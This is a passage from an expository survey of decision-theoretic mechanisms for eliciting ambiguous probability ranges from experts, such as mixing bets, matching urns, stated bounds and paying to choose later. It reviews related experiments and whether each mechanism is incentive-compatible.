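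Schmidt proves that such an expert never hedges outside her range. If the slope of the penalty has a limit, a large enough prize also makes the hedging zone equal the range. The proof assumes that a larger prize can always add as much utility as needed, which may not hold for someone who stops caring about more money at some point.

The other model, *smooth second-order preferences*, applies to an expert who holds a probability distribution over probabilities. She calculates her expected utility under each probability, applies a function that gives losses more weight than equal gains, and then averages the results. Her range here is the span of probabilities she thinks possible. She again hedges only at thresholds inside the range, and she always hedges at those close to her average probability.

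Let her think 20% and 50% equally likely to be the right figure, and let the function be −e^(−z), where z is the expected utility. The hedging zone then depends heavily on the prize:

| Utility of the prize | Thresholds at which she hedges |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33.5% to 35.8% |
| 10 | 22.7% to 43.6% |
| 100 | almost exactly 20% to 50% |

When the prize is small, the width of the zone depends mainly on the variance of her distribution, as Schmidt points out, and much less on its endpoints. In this example the variance is 0.0225 and the zone is about 2.3 points wide. A colleague who spreads her weight evenly between 20% and 50% has the same range but a third of the variance, so her zone would be less than one point wide. An experimenter comparing their zones would wrongly conclude that the first expert had a much wider range.

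He could check for this by raising the prize. If the zone widens, the original stakes were too low to bring out the whole range. Comparing one expert's zones for two events is safer than comparing zones across experts, provided the prize and her attitudes stay the same. Even then, a difference may reflect the shape of her distribution as well as its ends.

Partial hedges also help tell the models apart. Maxmin and alpha-maxmin experts hedge fully or not at all, except for ties at the ends of the zone, while experts of the other two kinds often hedge partially. Schmidt measures the degree of hedging by the *mixing intensity*, which is 0 when all the tickets are on one side and 1 for a full hedge.

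### Experts who like ambiguity

An expert with an α of one half or less never strictly prefers to hedge, so in an ordinary mixing bet she looks like someone with a single probability. Schmidt therefore proposes splitting each bet into two choices. In one, the expert must put at least a share t on the event, and in the other, at most t. Both choices include the full hedge.

Suppose a *maxmax* expert, who considers only the best case, has a range of 20% to 50%. At a threshold of 30%, she values betting everything on the event at 0.7 × 50% = 35% and betting everything against it at 0.3 × 80% = 24%. Both are better than the 21% from hedging, so she avoids the hedge in both choices. At thresholds outside her range, she avoids it in only one. The thresholds at which she avoids it in both choices therefore give her exact range. A maxmin expert hedges in both choices when the threshold is inside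 her range, while an expert with a single probability hedges in only one, except when the threshold equals that probability.

This would help with the laboratory expert whose α is 0.25 and whose range is 20% to 60%. The urn method's search wrongly suggests that her probability is exactly 40%. With split bets, she would avoid the hedge twice at every threshold between 30% and 50%. That interval is still only an inner bound on her range, but it shows that she has one.

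### Urns, shares and other people

Schmidt tested ordinary mixing bets, without the split version, on 88 students in Frankfurt. They could win €10, and a sealed envelope determined which one of their choices would count. The students bet on drawing a blue ball from an urn with 30 blue and 60 red balls, and on drawing a dotted ball from the same urn, where an unknown number of the red balls had dots. They also bet on whether the German stock index would rise by the end of the session, and on whether another participant had refused to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players earns more by refusing to cooperate, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both refuse.

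The thresholds ran from 10% to 90% in steps of ten points. Students first chose between pairs of options. For the blue ball at a threshold of 20%, the three options were:

- €10 if the ball is blue
- €10 if the ball is red and the student also draws a number from 1 to 25 out of 100
- €10 if the student draws a number from 1 to 20, whatever the colour of the ball

The last option is the full hedge. Students later divided their stake with a slider, which allowed partial hedges, but only about half had time to do this for every event.

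The pairwise choices gave these results:

| Event | What students knew about the odds | Hedged at more than one threshold |
|---|---|---|
| blue ball | exactly 1 in 3 | 15% |
| dotted ball | between 0 and 2 in 3 | 40% |
| stock index rises | general knowledge | 32% |
| other participant defects | the rules of the game | 29% |

Students hedged significantly more often on the stock index and the other participant than on the blue ball (p = 0.01 and p = 0.03). Schmidt concludes that students perceived almost as much ambiguity in these natural events as in the urn with the unknown dots. How often they hedged on these events did not differ significantly from how often they hedged on the dotted ball (p = 0.27 and p = 0.13), but with 88 students the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

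After the students saw ten more draws from the urn, far fewer hedged on the dotted ball, and the average midpoint of their answers moved towards the true share of 10%. On average, they put the chance that their partner would defect at 45%, and 46% of participants defected. Students who thought cooperation more likely were also more likely to cooperate, but hedging at several thresholds did not predict cooperation.

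These choices measure the width of a range only roughly. With thresholds ten points apart, the observed hedging zone can be up to 20 points narrower than the true one. An expert whose true zone runs from 20% to 50% and one whose zone runs from 26% to 44% might both hedge only at the 30% and 40% thresholds. A €10 prize may also be too small to reveal the whole range of someone with smooth preferences.

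Such preferences may be common, because few students used the slider as the maxmin model predicts. Only four had an average mixing intensity of 1. The intensity varied much more between students than between events, which suggests that it reflects a personal attitude. Schmidt also estimated a statistical model that allows for random errors. It put the average student's chance of being a maxmin type at 51%, which is little evidence either way because the model started from 50%.

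### Other reasons to hedge

People often spread their bets even when nothing is ambiguous. In *Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney, 2026), 900 people could combine two lotteries with known odds in any proportion. About half of the answers were real mixtures, which expected utility predicts only when a person is indifferent. Participants then chose between one of the original lotteries and the mixture they had made. Someone who preferred the mixture should have kept it, but less than 15% of the mixtures fitted this pattern. Between 75% and 80% fitted an explanation in which people prefer one lottery but choose with some error.

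The blue ball is a control for such habits in Schmidt's experiment. Students knew its odds, yet 15% of them hedged at more than one threshold. Some of this is probably error, because mistakes near the true probability cost very little. If the choice counted for payment, hedging cost a student 33 cents in expected winnings at the 30% threshold and 44 cents at the 40% threshold. If the same habits were equally common for the other events, they would account for 15 of the 40 percentage points of hedging on the dotted ball and about half of the hedging on the two natural events.

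The way Schmidt presented the choices also reduces the problem. In the pairwise questions, the full hedge appeared as a simple lottery, so nobody could choose it merely out of a habit of dividing things up. But students may have chosen it because it depends only on the number on a ticket, and many people dislike bets that also depend on a second uncertain thing, such as the colour of a ball.

Schmidt's statistical model allows for this dislike of two-part bets, random errors, probability weighting and hedging across separate bets. The estimates show a good deal of error and a moderate dislike of two-part bets. Even so, the average estimated width of the students' ranges is 40 points for the dotted ball, 37 for the stock index and 36 for the other participant, compared with 6 for the blue ball. The model starts from the same assumptions about all four events, so the difference comes from the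 students' choices.

The instructions may have contributed to that contrast. In the slider training, before any paid bets, Schmidt had students move everything to the red side in a bet with known odds and told them this was a sensible choice. For the dotted ball, Schmidt explained that a middle position would protect them from the unknown number of dots and had them select it. Students thus learned to take sides when the odds were known and to hedge when they were not, which is the difference the experiment was meant to measure. Other evidence suggests that the wish to hedge is less common without such guidance. In an experiment by Dominiak and Schnedler that Schmidt cites, only 16% of subjects valued a coin toss between two ambiguous bets more highly than the bets themselves.

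Schmidt also scored students on their experience with statistics and gambling. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with a fall in repeated hedging from 15% to 5% for the blue ball and from 29% to 15% for the stock index. The score made little difference for the dotted ball or the other participant. Experts who are used to working with probabilities may therefore hedge out of confusion less often than these students did, but nobody in the experiment was an expert on the event.

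## Stating a range and letting a random draw choose the bet

An expert could state the two ends of her range and let a random number decide which bet she holds, much as Karni's 2009 mechanism does with a single probability. This would be quicker than the urn method, which needs a search, or mixing bets, which need a choice at every threshold. Economists have designed such mechanisms for experts who follow the alpha-maxmin model and for those who follow the unanimity rule. Schmidt notes that these methods can identify more than mixing bets do, but suit fewer kinds of preferences or are harder to explain to subjects.

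### Two bounds and an attitude

*Eliciting Ambiguous Beliefs Under α-Maxmin Preference* (Bose and Daripa, 2016) starts with the case where the experimenter already knows the expert's ambiguity attitude, α. The expert states a lower and an upper bound on the event's probability. A coin toss determines whether the bet is on the event or against it, and the experimenter draws two random numbers between 0% and 100%.

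If the coin selects the bet on the event, he calculates

α × lower draw + (1 − α) × higher draw

and compares it with the same sum for her two bounds. If the draws give at least as high a figure, she gets a lottery with that chance of winning. If they give a lower one, she gets the bet on the event. When the coin selects the bet against the event, he first subtracts all four numbers from 100%, so that her upper bound supplies the worst case.

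The expert with a range of 20% to 60% for the laboratory milestone and an α of 0.75 values the bet on the milestone at 30% and the bet against it at 50%. Her honest report sets the cutoffs at exactly these values. If the coin selects the bet on the milestone and the draws are 10% and 70%, the weighted sum is 25% and she keeps the bet. If the draws are 30% and 50%, the sum is 35% and she gets the lottery, which she prefers.

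Each half of the procedure is therefore Karni's mechanism with a calculated cutoff. If the expert reports "exactly 40%", the cutoffs rise to 40% and 60%, and she sometimes gets a bet when she would prefer the lottery. With a $100 prize, this costs her the equivalent of about 71 cents on average. Unless α is one half, only one pair of bounds produces both correct cutoffs.

All this tells the experimenter no more than the two matching probabilities would. To find α as well, Bose and Daripa add a bet whose chance of winning lies somewhere between two random draws, and they tell the expert nothing else about it. It works like a bet on a partly known urn. The expert states her α, and the experimenter draws a third number, β. She gets either the ambiguous bet or a lottery whose chance of winning is

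β × lower draw + (1 − β) × higher draw.

She gets the lottery if this chance is at least as high as the same sum with her stated α in place of β.

Suppose the draws are 10% and 50%, so the ambiguous bet is worth 0.20 to her. If she claims an α of 0.9 and β is 0.8, she gets a lottery with an 18% chance of winning, which is worth less than the ambiguous bet she would have received by telling the truth. If she claims 0.6 and β is 0.7, she gets the ambiguous bet, but telling the truth would have earned her a lottery with a 22% chance. Bose and Daripa (2022), in *Eliciting ambiguous beliefs using constructed ambiguous acts*, call this use of artificial ambiguous bets their main conceptual contribution, because the usual kind of choices cannot identify α.

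In the full mechanism, the expert reports both bounds and α, and a coin toss decides which of the two parts counts. If only the part about the milestone counted, she could just as well report an α of 1 and a range of 30% to 50%, since this gives the same cutoffs, 30% and 50%, as the truth. But she loses by misstating α in the other part, and once α is correct, only her true range is best. Bose and Daripa conclude that reporting truthfully is her unique best response.

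That conclusion doesn't account for the fact that her stated α also sets the lotteries' chances of winning in the milestone part, where a lower α puts more weight on the higher draw. If she claims an α of 0.65 and a range of about 7% to 73%, both cutoffs stay correct, but the lotteries improve. With a $100 prize, she gains about 80 cents on average from the better lotteries and loses about 8 cents in the part that measures α. The experimenter can remove this incentive to misreport by drawing a single number for the milestone part and using it directly as the lottery's chance of winning, as Bose and Daripa suggest for maxmin experts. Her stated α then affects only the cutoffs in that part, and telling the truth is her unique best response unless her α is one half.

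Unlike the search in the urn method, this version also works when α is below one half. For example, if an expert with an α of 0.25 values the two bets at 0.50 and 0.70, only a range of 20% to 60% is consistent with those values.

Even with a single draw, the expert has only a weak incentive to report α correctly, and the width of her reported range depends heavily on α. If our expert wants to seem less sure of herself, she can claim an α of 0.65 and a range of 7% to 73%, which now costs her the 8 cents and gains her nothing. For the same 8 cents, she could claim an α of 0.85 and a range of 26% to 54%. The midpoint stays at 40%, but the width can be anything from 29 to 67 points.

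Another problem is that the mechanism gives some experts no reason to reveal that they have a single probability. An expert who maximises expected utility and treats every chance between the two draws as equally likely values the ambiguous bet at the midpoint, so her α is one half. She then loses nothing by reporting any range centred on her probability.

Bose and Daripa also require the coin toss to come before anyone learns whether the event occurred, because otherwise the expert may treat the toss as a hedge. Suppose a maxmin expert with the same range faces the simpler version of the mechanism for an α of 1, which needs only one draw. If she judges each possible bet by itself, she values an honest report at a 55% chance of the prize and a report of "exactly 50%" at 52.5%. If she instead evaluates all the possible bets together, the honest report gives her at worst a 59% chance, while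 "exactly 50%" gives her 62.5% whether or not the event occurs. The impossibility result for scores then applies to her.

With a milestone in 2035, the experimenter can easily toss the coin first. But the expert has to report before the toss, so she can still consider the package as a whole. Somebody must also observe the milestone eventually, although the part that measures α can pay out on the same day.

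### Paying to choose later

Under the unanimity rule, an expert cannot rank a lottery against a bet on the event when the lottery's chance of winning lies within her probability range. Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, use the width of this range to measure how incomplete her beliefs about the event are. They show that the width does not depend on the prizes or her attitude to risk.

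To elicit it, they use a mechanism that Karni published in 2020. The expert states a lower and an upper bound. At an interim date, the experimenter draws a number between 0% and 100%, with every value equally likely:

| Number drawn | What the expert gets |
|---|---|
| at or below her lower bound | the bet on the event |
| at or above her upper bound | a lottery whose chance of winning is the number drawn |
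| between her bounds | a choice between the two, minus a small fee |

The experimenter deducts the fee whichever option she chooses and whether or not she wins. He pays her after verifying whether the event occurred.

An undecided expert will pay this fee only if she expects to be less undecided at the interim date. Karni and Vierø assume that by then she will have received a signal, "a subconscious impulse or some exogenous information", that selects a probability from her range at random. She then chooses as if that probability were her own.

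An expert whose range is 20% to 60% loses by stating a wider one. If she reports 10% to 70% and the draw is 65%, she pays the fee and gets a lottery that an honest report would have given her free. A draw of 15% also costs her the fee, because she will choose the bet whatever her signal is. If she states a narrower range, she loses choices she would have paid for. Suppose she reports 30% to 50%. With a draw of 55%, she gets the lottery at once, while an honest report would have let her wait and take the bet if her signal turned out to be 58%. With a draw of 25%, she is stuck with the bet even if her signal turns out to be 22%, when she would prefer the lottery.

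Karni and Vierø state that if the fee is small enough, the true range is her unique dominant strategy, meaning that it is best for her whatever the draw. This is a little too strong. When the draw is very close to one end of her range, her signal is very unlikely to change the choice, so waiting is worth less than any given fee. She does better to leave those draws out of her range. The size of the effect depends on how she expects her signal to fall. If every probability from 20% to 60% is equally likely, the prize is $100 and she simply maximises her expected payment, she reports as follows:

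| Fee | Range she reports | What she loses if she reports 0% to 100% instead |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | exactly 40% | $4.33 |
| $1 | 29% to 51% | 72 cents |
| 10 cents | 23% to 57% | 6 cents |
| 1 cent | 21% to 59% | 0.6 cents |

A large fee makes the expert look more precise than she is, and a small one gives her hardly any reason not to exaggerate her range. Ten cents seems a reasonable compromise for an expert with no other motive, but six cents will not deter someone who wants to appear cautious from exaggerating.

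What the experimenter learns also depends on how the expert deals with options she cannot rank. Several experts with the same range of 20% to 60% would report quite different things:

| How the expert decides | What she reports |
|---|---|
| waits for a signal | close to 20% to 60% |
| maxmin model | exactly 20% |
| alpha-maxmin model with α = 0.75 | exactly 30% |
| keeps the bet unless the lottery is better under every prior | exactly 60% |

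The last three already know what they will choose, so they will not pay to postpone the choice. Karni and Vierø discuss maxmin experts and those who keep the bet by default, and see it as an advantage of the mechanism that neither will postpone. But this is a serious limitation for an experimenter who wants the range, because each of these experts looks like someone with a single probability. The experimenter can detect them by also asking about the opposite event. The maxmin expert would say "exactly 40%" for the machines falling short, so her two answers would add up to only 60%.

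There is some evidence that people will pay to postpone a choice. Karni and Vierø cite an experiment by Danan and Ziegelmeyer in which subjects could take a lottery, take a sure sum, or pay a small penalty to decide later. Most chose to decide later. But the lottery had known odds, so the subjects must have been unsure of their attitude to risk rather than of a probability. Karni and Vierø also cite an experiment by Cettolin and Riedl in which subjects could choose a bet, a lottery or a 50–50 mixture of the two. About half chose the mixture several times but sometimes refused to pay to keep it, which is consistent with being unable to rank the options.

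Karni and Vierø also measure overall incompleteness by replacing the lotteries with sums of money. The resulting range reflects the expert's uncertainty about her attitude to risk as well as about the event. If our expert is sure she is neutral to risk, she cannot rank a $100 bet on the milestone against sums from $20 to $60. If she is also unsure whether her utility is the amount of money or its square root, the lower end of that range falls to $4. An experimenter who wants only her probability range should therefore use lotteries.

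### Predicting one's own choice

The bounds do not show which probability the expert expects to use when she has to choose. Karni has also designed mechanisms for eliciting this *second-order belief*, a distribution over probabilities. *A Mechanism for Eliciting Second-Order Beliefs and the Inclination to Choose* (Karni 2018) describes how to elicit beliefs about sets of prior or posterior probabilities and uses them to measure how inclined a person is to choose one option over another. The 2020 mechanism elicits both the range and the second-order belief.

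Karni (2021), *Incomplete risk attitudes and random choice behavior*, describes a related mechanism for attitudes to risk that lets an experimenter pay for such a prediction. A subject first states the probability a that she will choose a lottery over a sure sum, then makes the choice 15 or 30 minutes later. Her fee is based on the Brier score of her prediction, so it is proportional to (1 − a)² if she takes the lottery and to a² if she takes the sum.

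The same fees can be applied to a bet on the milestone and a lottery with the same prize. If the expert expects to choose the bet with chance λ, her expected fee is proportional to

λ(1 − a)² + (1 − λ)a²,

which is lowest at a = λ. Her answers for different lotteries trace out her whole second-order belief:

| Lottery's chance of winning | Expects any signal from 20% to 60%, all equally likely | Expects 20% or 60%, equally likely | Certain of 40% |
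|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each entry is the chance she gives to choosing the bet. Her range consists of the lotteries for which that chance is above 0% and below 100%.

Because the fee depends on a choice she controls, she can change that choice to lower the fee. Suppose the lottery's chance is 21%, the fee is $1 times the squared error, and she thinks her signal is equally likely to fall anywhere from 20% to 60%. The honest answer is 97.5%, which costs her about 2.4 cents in expected fees. If she says 100% and takes the bet whatever her signal is, she pays no fee and loses only 1.3 cents on average from sometimes holding the wrong option. Karni's theorem for risk attitudes allows for this. It guarantees that a risk-averse subject's answers come as close to the truth as the experimenter likes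 if he makes the stakes and fees small enough, but not that they are exactly true.

In *Dynamic Belief Elicitation*, Chambers and Lambert (2018) raise a more general objection to Karni's 2018 work. Karni thinks the mechanisms are useful for people with nonstandard preferences, but Chambers and Lambert argue that the incentives fail for these people because they would manipulate their later reports. Chambers and Lambert's own method gives strict incentives, but it assumes the expert starts with a single probability and revises it by Bayes' rule as she learns more.

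Chambers and Lambert elicit what an expert expects to learn by offering her menus of bets from which she will choose later. For example, she could take a sure sum now, or wait until the interim date and then choose between $10 if the milestone occurs and $10 if it does not. If she expects her probability of the milestone to stay at 40%, waiting is worth $6.00 to her, since she will bet against the milestone. Waiting is worth $6.25 if she thinks her probability is equally likely to end up anywhere from 20% to 60%, and $7.00 if she thinks it is equally likely to become 20% or 60%. She would therefore take a sure $6.10 only in the first case, and a sure $6.50 in the first two. Chambers and Lambert prove that for any two different beliefs about what she will learn, some pair of menus will separate them.

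The reported range also depends heavily on the interim date. A colleague may hold a probability of 40% today and expect a robotics trial next month to move it to 20% or 60%. If the interim date falls after the trial, she will pay to wait and will report a range, even though her current probability is precise. A gap of half an hour mostly avoids this problem, but it leaves little time for any signal except an impulse.

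All these mechanisms for beliefs require the experimenter to observe the event before the final payment.

### Whether the precision comes back

If an expert declines to name a probability but says that every figure from 20% to 60% is equally likely to be right, she has given each figure an exact weight. The weighted average is 40%, and in Chambers and Lambert's theory this must equal her present probability. On this view, her second-order belief makes the range redundant, and it requires far more precision than the single number she declined to give. She could answer that the weights are imprecise too, but then she needs a set of second-order beliefs, and the same question arises about that set.

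One reply is that the average matters only to someone who acts on it. *Eliciting Second-Order Beliefs* (Bose and Daripa, 2017) studies people who don't simply average the probabilities they consider possible. They value a bet that is equally likely to have a 20% or a 60% chance of winning differently from a bet with a 40% chance. Such people can make Ellsberg's choices. The paper shows that an experimenter can vary the prizes to identify both the probabilities they consider possible and the weights they attach to them. *Second-Order Representations* (Evren, 2024) likewise derives a unique second-order belief from choices, under a wide variety of attitudes to ambiguity.

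This reply shows that a second-order belief can affect behaviour differently from a single probability, but it does not explain how an expert with no grounds for choosing a number could have grounds for choosing the weights.

Karni's mechanisms suggest another answer, because their weights describe what the expert will do, not how likely the milestone is. She may have no idea which probability is right and still know from experience that she usually takes the cautious side. If the experimenter wants only her bounds, the expert hardly needs to know the weights, because with a very small fee, almost any weights that extend to both ends of her range lead her to report nearly the same range.

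She must still expect to make up her mind, though. Levi's expert, who has concluded that any number would be arbitrary, has no reason to think that half an hour will change this, and so no reason to pay for the delay. The mechanism is better suited to people who waver than to people who have decided that the evidence supports only a range. Karni (2021) proposes two tests of the theory of wavering but does not run them. One is to ask people how likely they are to make each choice and then have them choose many times. The other is to compare the predictions of a large group with one choice from each member.

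## How departures from expected utility weaken the guarantees

All of these mechanisms rely on an assumption about how the expert values bets, and the experimenter seldom knows whether that assumption is true of the expert. The table shows what each mechanism recovers from different kinds of expert, assuming that each expert judges every choice by itself, dislikes ambiguity if she has a probability range, and has the same attitude to urns as to events in her own field.

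| How she values bets | Lists of lotteries, for the event and its opposite | Urn method | Mixing bets | Stated bounds and attitude | Paying to choose later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| expected utility | exact | midpoint only | exact | midpoint only | exact |
| probability weighting, single probability | exact | midpoint only | exact | midpoint only | exact |
| maxmin | exact | exact | exact | exact | lower end |
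| alpha-maxmin, α between 0.5 and 1 | inner bound | exact | inner bound | exact | one point in the range |
| variational | inner bound | no guarantee | inner bound, exact if the prize is large enough | no guarantee | one point in the range |
| smooth | inner bound | no guarantee | inner bound, close to exact for large prizes | no guarantee | one point in the range |
| unanimity rule | points in the range | no guarantee | inner bound, if she hedges at all | no guarantee | nearly exact, if she expects to make up her mind |

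The "Exact" entry in the maxmin row is less useful than it looks, because maxmin and alpha-maxmin experts give the same kind of answers to the lists and the mixing bets. The experimenter therefore cannot tell whether he has the whole range or only part of it.

An expert who maximises expected utility throughout, and sees no reason why the unknown balls should favour either colour, judges the urns as if her α were one half. Any urn with the right midpoint then matches, which explains the "midpoint only" entries. In practice the search would probably still lead to a form with a single probability, since it drifts towards urns with known proportions. Abdellaoui and colleagues say that their method works equally well for experts with a single probability, and it does if such an expert is still wary of urns with unknown contents. Experts with an α of one half may be rare, because every subject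 in the three experiments had at least one event for which they chose the urn both times or the event both times, and someone with that α would do so only by mistake.

Probability weighting does little harm if the expert has a single probability. Schmidt (2019), in *Elicitation of ambiguous beliefs with mixing bets*, points out that each option then gives her a single chance of winning. Weighting changes how much she values a chance, but not which of two chances is larger, so she never strictly prefers to hedge. For the same reason, she can treat a whole list of lotteries as one gamble and still answer honestly, since there is only one prize and honesty gives her the best overall chance of winning it.

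The urn method offers no guarantee for smooth or variational preferences because experts with these preferences care about more than the two ends of the range. Suppose an expert with smooth preferences thinks the milestone's probability is equally likely to be 20% or 60%, and thinks every possible number of red balls in a partly known urn is equally likely. She finds an urn with a range of 20% to 60% less ambiguous than the milestone, because the urn's possibilities are spread evenly across the range while the milestone's two lie at its ends. If her aversion to ambiguity is mild, the matching urn has a range of about 5% to 75%, so the method makes her look much less precise than she is. Mixing bets can't make an expert look less precise than she is.

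### Which kind of expert is typical

Experiments do not favour any one row of the table. *Discriminating between Models of Ambiguity Attitude* (Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji, 2014) compared the alpha-maxmin model with smooth preferences. An urn with equal numbers of blue and red balls illustrates the idea. Some balls of each colour are marked, in unknown proportions that the experimenter sets separately. The chance of drawing a marked blue ball is either 10% or 40%, and likewise for a marked red one. A person can bet on marked blue, bet on marked red, or let a coin decide between the two bets.

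The coin makes no difference to an alpha-maxmin person, because her overall chance still ranges from 10% to 40%. A person with smooth preferences likes the coin, because her chance is 25% whenever one proportion is high and the other is low. Among subjects who reacted to ambiguity, Cubitt and colleagues found more support for smooth preferences than for alpha-maxmin, especially among those who disliked ambiguity.

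*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed the choices of 154 people who repeatedly divided a budget among three assets. One asset paid off with a known chance of one third, and the other two with unknown chances that added up to two thirds. The alpha-maxmin model explained 43% of the subjects better than a model with a single, even probability, which was better for 45%. In the *Difficult Decisions* experiment, choices that did not fit expected utility usually did not fit very general models of people who can rank all their options either. People whose choices fit neither would belong in the last row. They also tended to randomise deliberately, which suggests that they might hedge in mixing bets.

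Mixing bets are the safest choice for an experimenter who knows nothing about an expert's preferences. At worst, they make her probabilities look more precise than they are, though this error can be large when the prizes are small. The urn method guarantees more but requires stronger assumptions about her preferences.

### Random selection as a hedge

Random selection encourages the expert to judge each choice by itself, but it also lets her avoid the ambiguity. Howard Raiffa made a similar point in a 1961 reply to Ellsberg, arguing that a person can use a random device to turn unknown odds into known ones.

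Take a maxmin expert with a range of 20% to 60%. She makes two choices, each for the same prize, and a coin toss decides which one counts:

- the bet on the milestone, or a lottery with a 45% chance
- the bet against the milestone, or a lottery with a 45% chance

Judged separately, the two bets are worth 20% and 40% to her, so she takes the lottery both times and reveals that she has a range. But suppose she considers the two choices together. If she takes both bets and the milestone occurs, she wins when the coin selects the first choice. If it does not occur, she wins when the coin selects the second. Her chance of winning is 50% either way, which is better than the lottery's 45%. She therefore takes both bets, and the experimenter concludes that her probability may be a precise figure between 45% and 55%.

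Hedging across bets can hide an expert's whole range. Suppose she faces mixing bets at every threshold from 0% to 100%, with one drawn at random for payment. If she hedges within each bet from 20% to 60%, as the maxmin model predicts for separate choices, her overall chance of winning is about 33% in the worst case. If she instead bets entirely on the milestone at thresholds below 50% and entirely against it at thresholds above, her chance is 37.5% whether or not the milestone occurs. Her choices then look like those of someone certain that the probability is 50%.

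The mechanism for stated bounds puts the coin toss before anyone knows the outcome, because the order of events might matter. An expert who reasons one step at a time then does not see the toss as a hedge, because it will leave her holding a single ambiguous bet, so she chooses honestly. But if she cares only about her overall chance of winning, the order makes no difference.

In *Randomize at your own Risk*, Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021) ran an experiment in which subjects bet on the colour of a chip from one of two bags, each holding two chips. The known bag held one red chip and one blue, and the unknown bag held any combination of the two colours. A winning bet paid €10 on the known bag and €10.20 on the unknown bag, so anyone who chose the known bag accepted a smaller prize to avoid ambiguity. One group picked a colour and then made a single choice between the bags. The others chose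 a bag for each colour, and a die roll determined which choice counted.

| What subjects did | Subjects | Always took the known bag |
|---|---|---|
| one choice | 84 | 50% |
| two choices, die rolled before they chose | 87 | 29% |
| two choices, die rolled after the chips were drawn | 87 | 25% |

Two more groups made six choices each, with similar results. Baillon and colleagues conclude that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects treated their choices as a single problem and hedged. Rolling the die first made no significant difference (p = 0.73), even though each subject held a sealed envelope containing the choice that would count. This surprised Baillon and colleagues, who had expected the envelope to make people consider each choice separately.

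The halving may overstate the effect. Subjects in the two-choice groups had to take the known bag twice to count as averse, while those in the first group had to take it only once, so careless answers would lower the count more in the two-choice groups. Baillon and colleagues rule out purely random answers, since the four possible pairs of choices were far from equally common, but they do not rule out some carelessness. If we count choices instead of people, the two-choice groups took the known bag about 43% of the time, a much smaller drop from 50%. The results from the six-choice groups, however, support the hedging explanation. Most subjects there who were not strictly averse to ambiguity seemed neutral or weakly averse, as hedgers would, and few sought it out.

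A follow-up with 215 people in 2020, which the pandemic cut short, found a weaker effect. The share who avoided the unknown bag was 11 percentage points lower with random selection, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.093). Here the experimenter filled the unknown bag only after the random selection, which should have made the hedge useless to anyone who expected the bag to turn out badly. Baillon and colleagues also cite an experiment by Jörg Oechssler and colleagues in which about half of the subjects chose a hedge, whether or not they were averse to ambiguity, the same share that indifference would have produced.

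Theorists have begun to ask whether people might dislike random selection. *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (Akita and Nakamura, 2025) models a person who can narrow her set of priors by thinking harder, but thinking takes effort. A random draw before the uncertainty resolves gives her no hedge, because she still ends up with an ambiguous bet. The draw also gives her more events to think about.

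Suppose our maxmin expert can narrow her range for the milestone from 20%–60% to 30%–50%, but she dislikes the effort as much as losing 6 percentage points of winning chance. If the bet on the milestone is sure to count, the effort raises her worst-case chance of winning by 10 points, so it is worth making. Now suppose a coin flip will choose between this bet and one on an unrelated milestone, for which she has the same range and could narrow it with the same effort. Effort on either bet now raises her overall worst case by only 5 points, so she makes none and keeps both of the wider ranges. An expert who is paid for one answer out of forty has even less reason to think hard about each, and might report wider ranges than she would if there were only one question.

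Akita and Nakamura's theory does not fit the bag experiment well. The subjects avoided ambiguity less under random selection, even when the die came first. Under the theory, people who dislike an early draw would avoid ambiguity at least as much as they do without random selection. But those subjects had nothing to think about, since they could not have worked out what was in the bag however hard they tried.

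Asking each subject for only one choice and paying for it, as in the first group, prevents hedging across choices but reveals very little about that person's range. An experimenter with hundreds of subjects can give each a different question and study the group, but this doesn't work with a panel of ten experts. Experimenters can also try to reduce hedging by presenting the questions on separate screens or days and saying little about the draw. Baillon and colleagues put all the choices on one page and stressed the order of events to give hedging the best chance to appear. They leave open how much less hedging there would be if the choices were presented differently.

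### Strategic answers to the urn method

An expert who considers both lists of the urn method at once can do more than hedge, because her report determines which urns are on the lists. Abdellaoui and colleagues calculated the best report for such an expert, assuming that she follows the alpha-maxmin model and averages the values of the bets she might receive. With rare exceptions, the best report is exactly 0%, exactly 100%, or the full range from 0% to 100%.

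Take the expert with a range of 20% to 60% and an α of 0.75:

| Report | What she receives | Average value, as a chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 0% | the bet against the milestone | 50% |
| exactly 100% | the bet on the milestone | 30% |
| 0% to 100% | a bet on red or on blue | 62.5% |
| 20% to 60% (honest) | any of these bets | 50% |

Reporting 0% to 100% benefits an expert because it fills the lists with attractive urns. The red list then contains urns with anything from 0 to 100 guaranteed red balls and no guaranteed blue ones, so every ball that is not guaranteed might also be red. The blue list is equally favourable. An expert who also lets her bets on the two colours offset each other does better still, because her overall chance of winning is 75% whatever the mix of colours among the unknown balls, provided the mix is the same in every urn. She would report exactly 0% or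 exactly 100% only if she were nearly sure about the event.

Very few subjects answered like this. In the chip experiment, 95 of the 101 subjects never gave any of the three extreme answers, and the other six gave one each. Across all three experiments, only one of the 233 subjects gave extreme answers for more than half of the events. Some of these answers may have been honest. Six students gave them about mathematics marks, and hardly any candidates had scored as low as some of the thresholds.

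The count could miss a few strategic subjects. The calculation treats all the urns on the two lists as equally likely, but in the experiments the computer drew a colour first and then an urn from that colour's list. With this procedure, a strategic subject who thought an event very unlikely might do best to report a range such as 0% to 90%, which would not count as extreme. Still, subjects whose ranges narrowed from 64 points to 10 as they saw more chips were clearly not reporting strategically in this way.

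Strategic answers were thus much rarer here than hedging in the bag experiment. This is probably because the link between the lists is hard to see on a slider, whereas the chance to hedge is obvious when two opposite bets appear on one page. Hedging between separate forms would be harder to detect. The subjects who judged Paris temperatures gave matching probabilities for each event and for its opposite, and one of these lists might determine their payment. Anyone who hedged between the two would have given answers that added up to nearly 1. The average shortfall of 0.16 may therefore understate how much these subjects disliked ambiguity.

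### Different attitudes to urns and to one's own field

The urn method cancels out the expert's attitude to ambiguity only if that attitude is the same for urns as for events. Abdellaoui and colleagues defend this assumption by treating α as a taste. Economists usually assume that a person has the same utility function for money whether she is betting on dice or on the weather, and using a single α makes the same assumption about her attitude to ambiguity.

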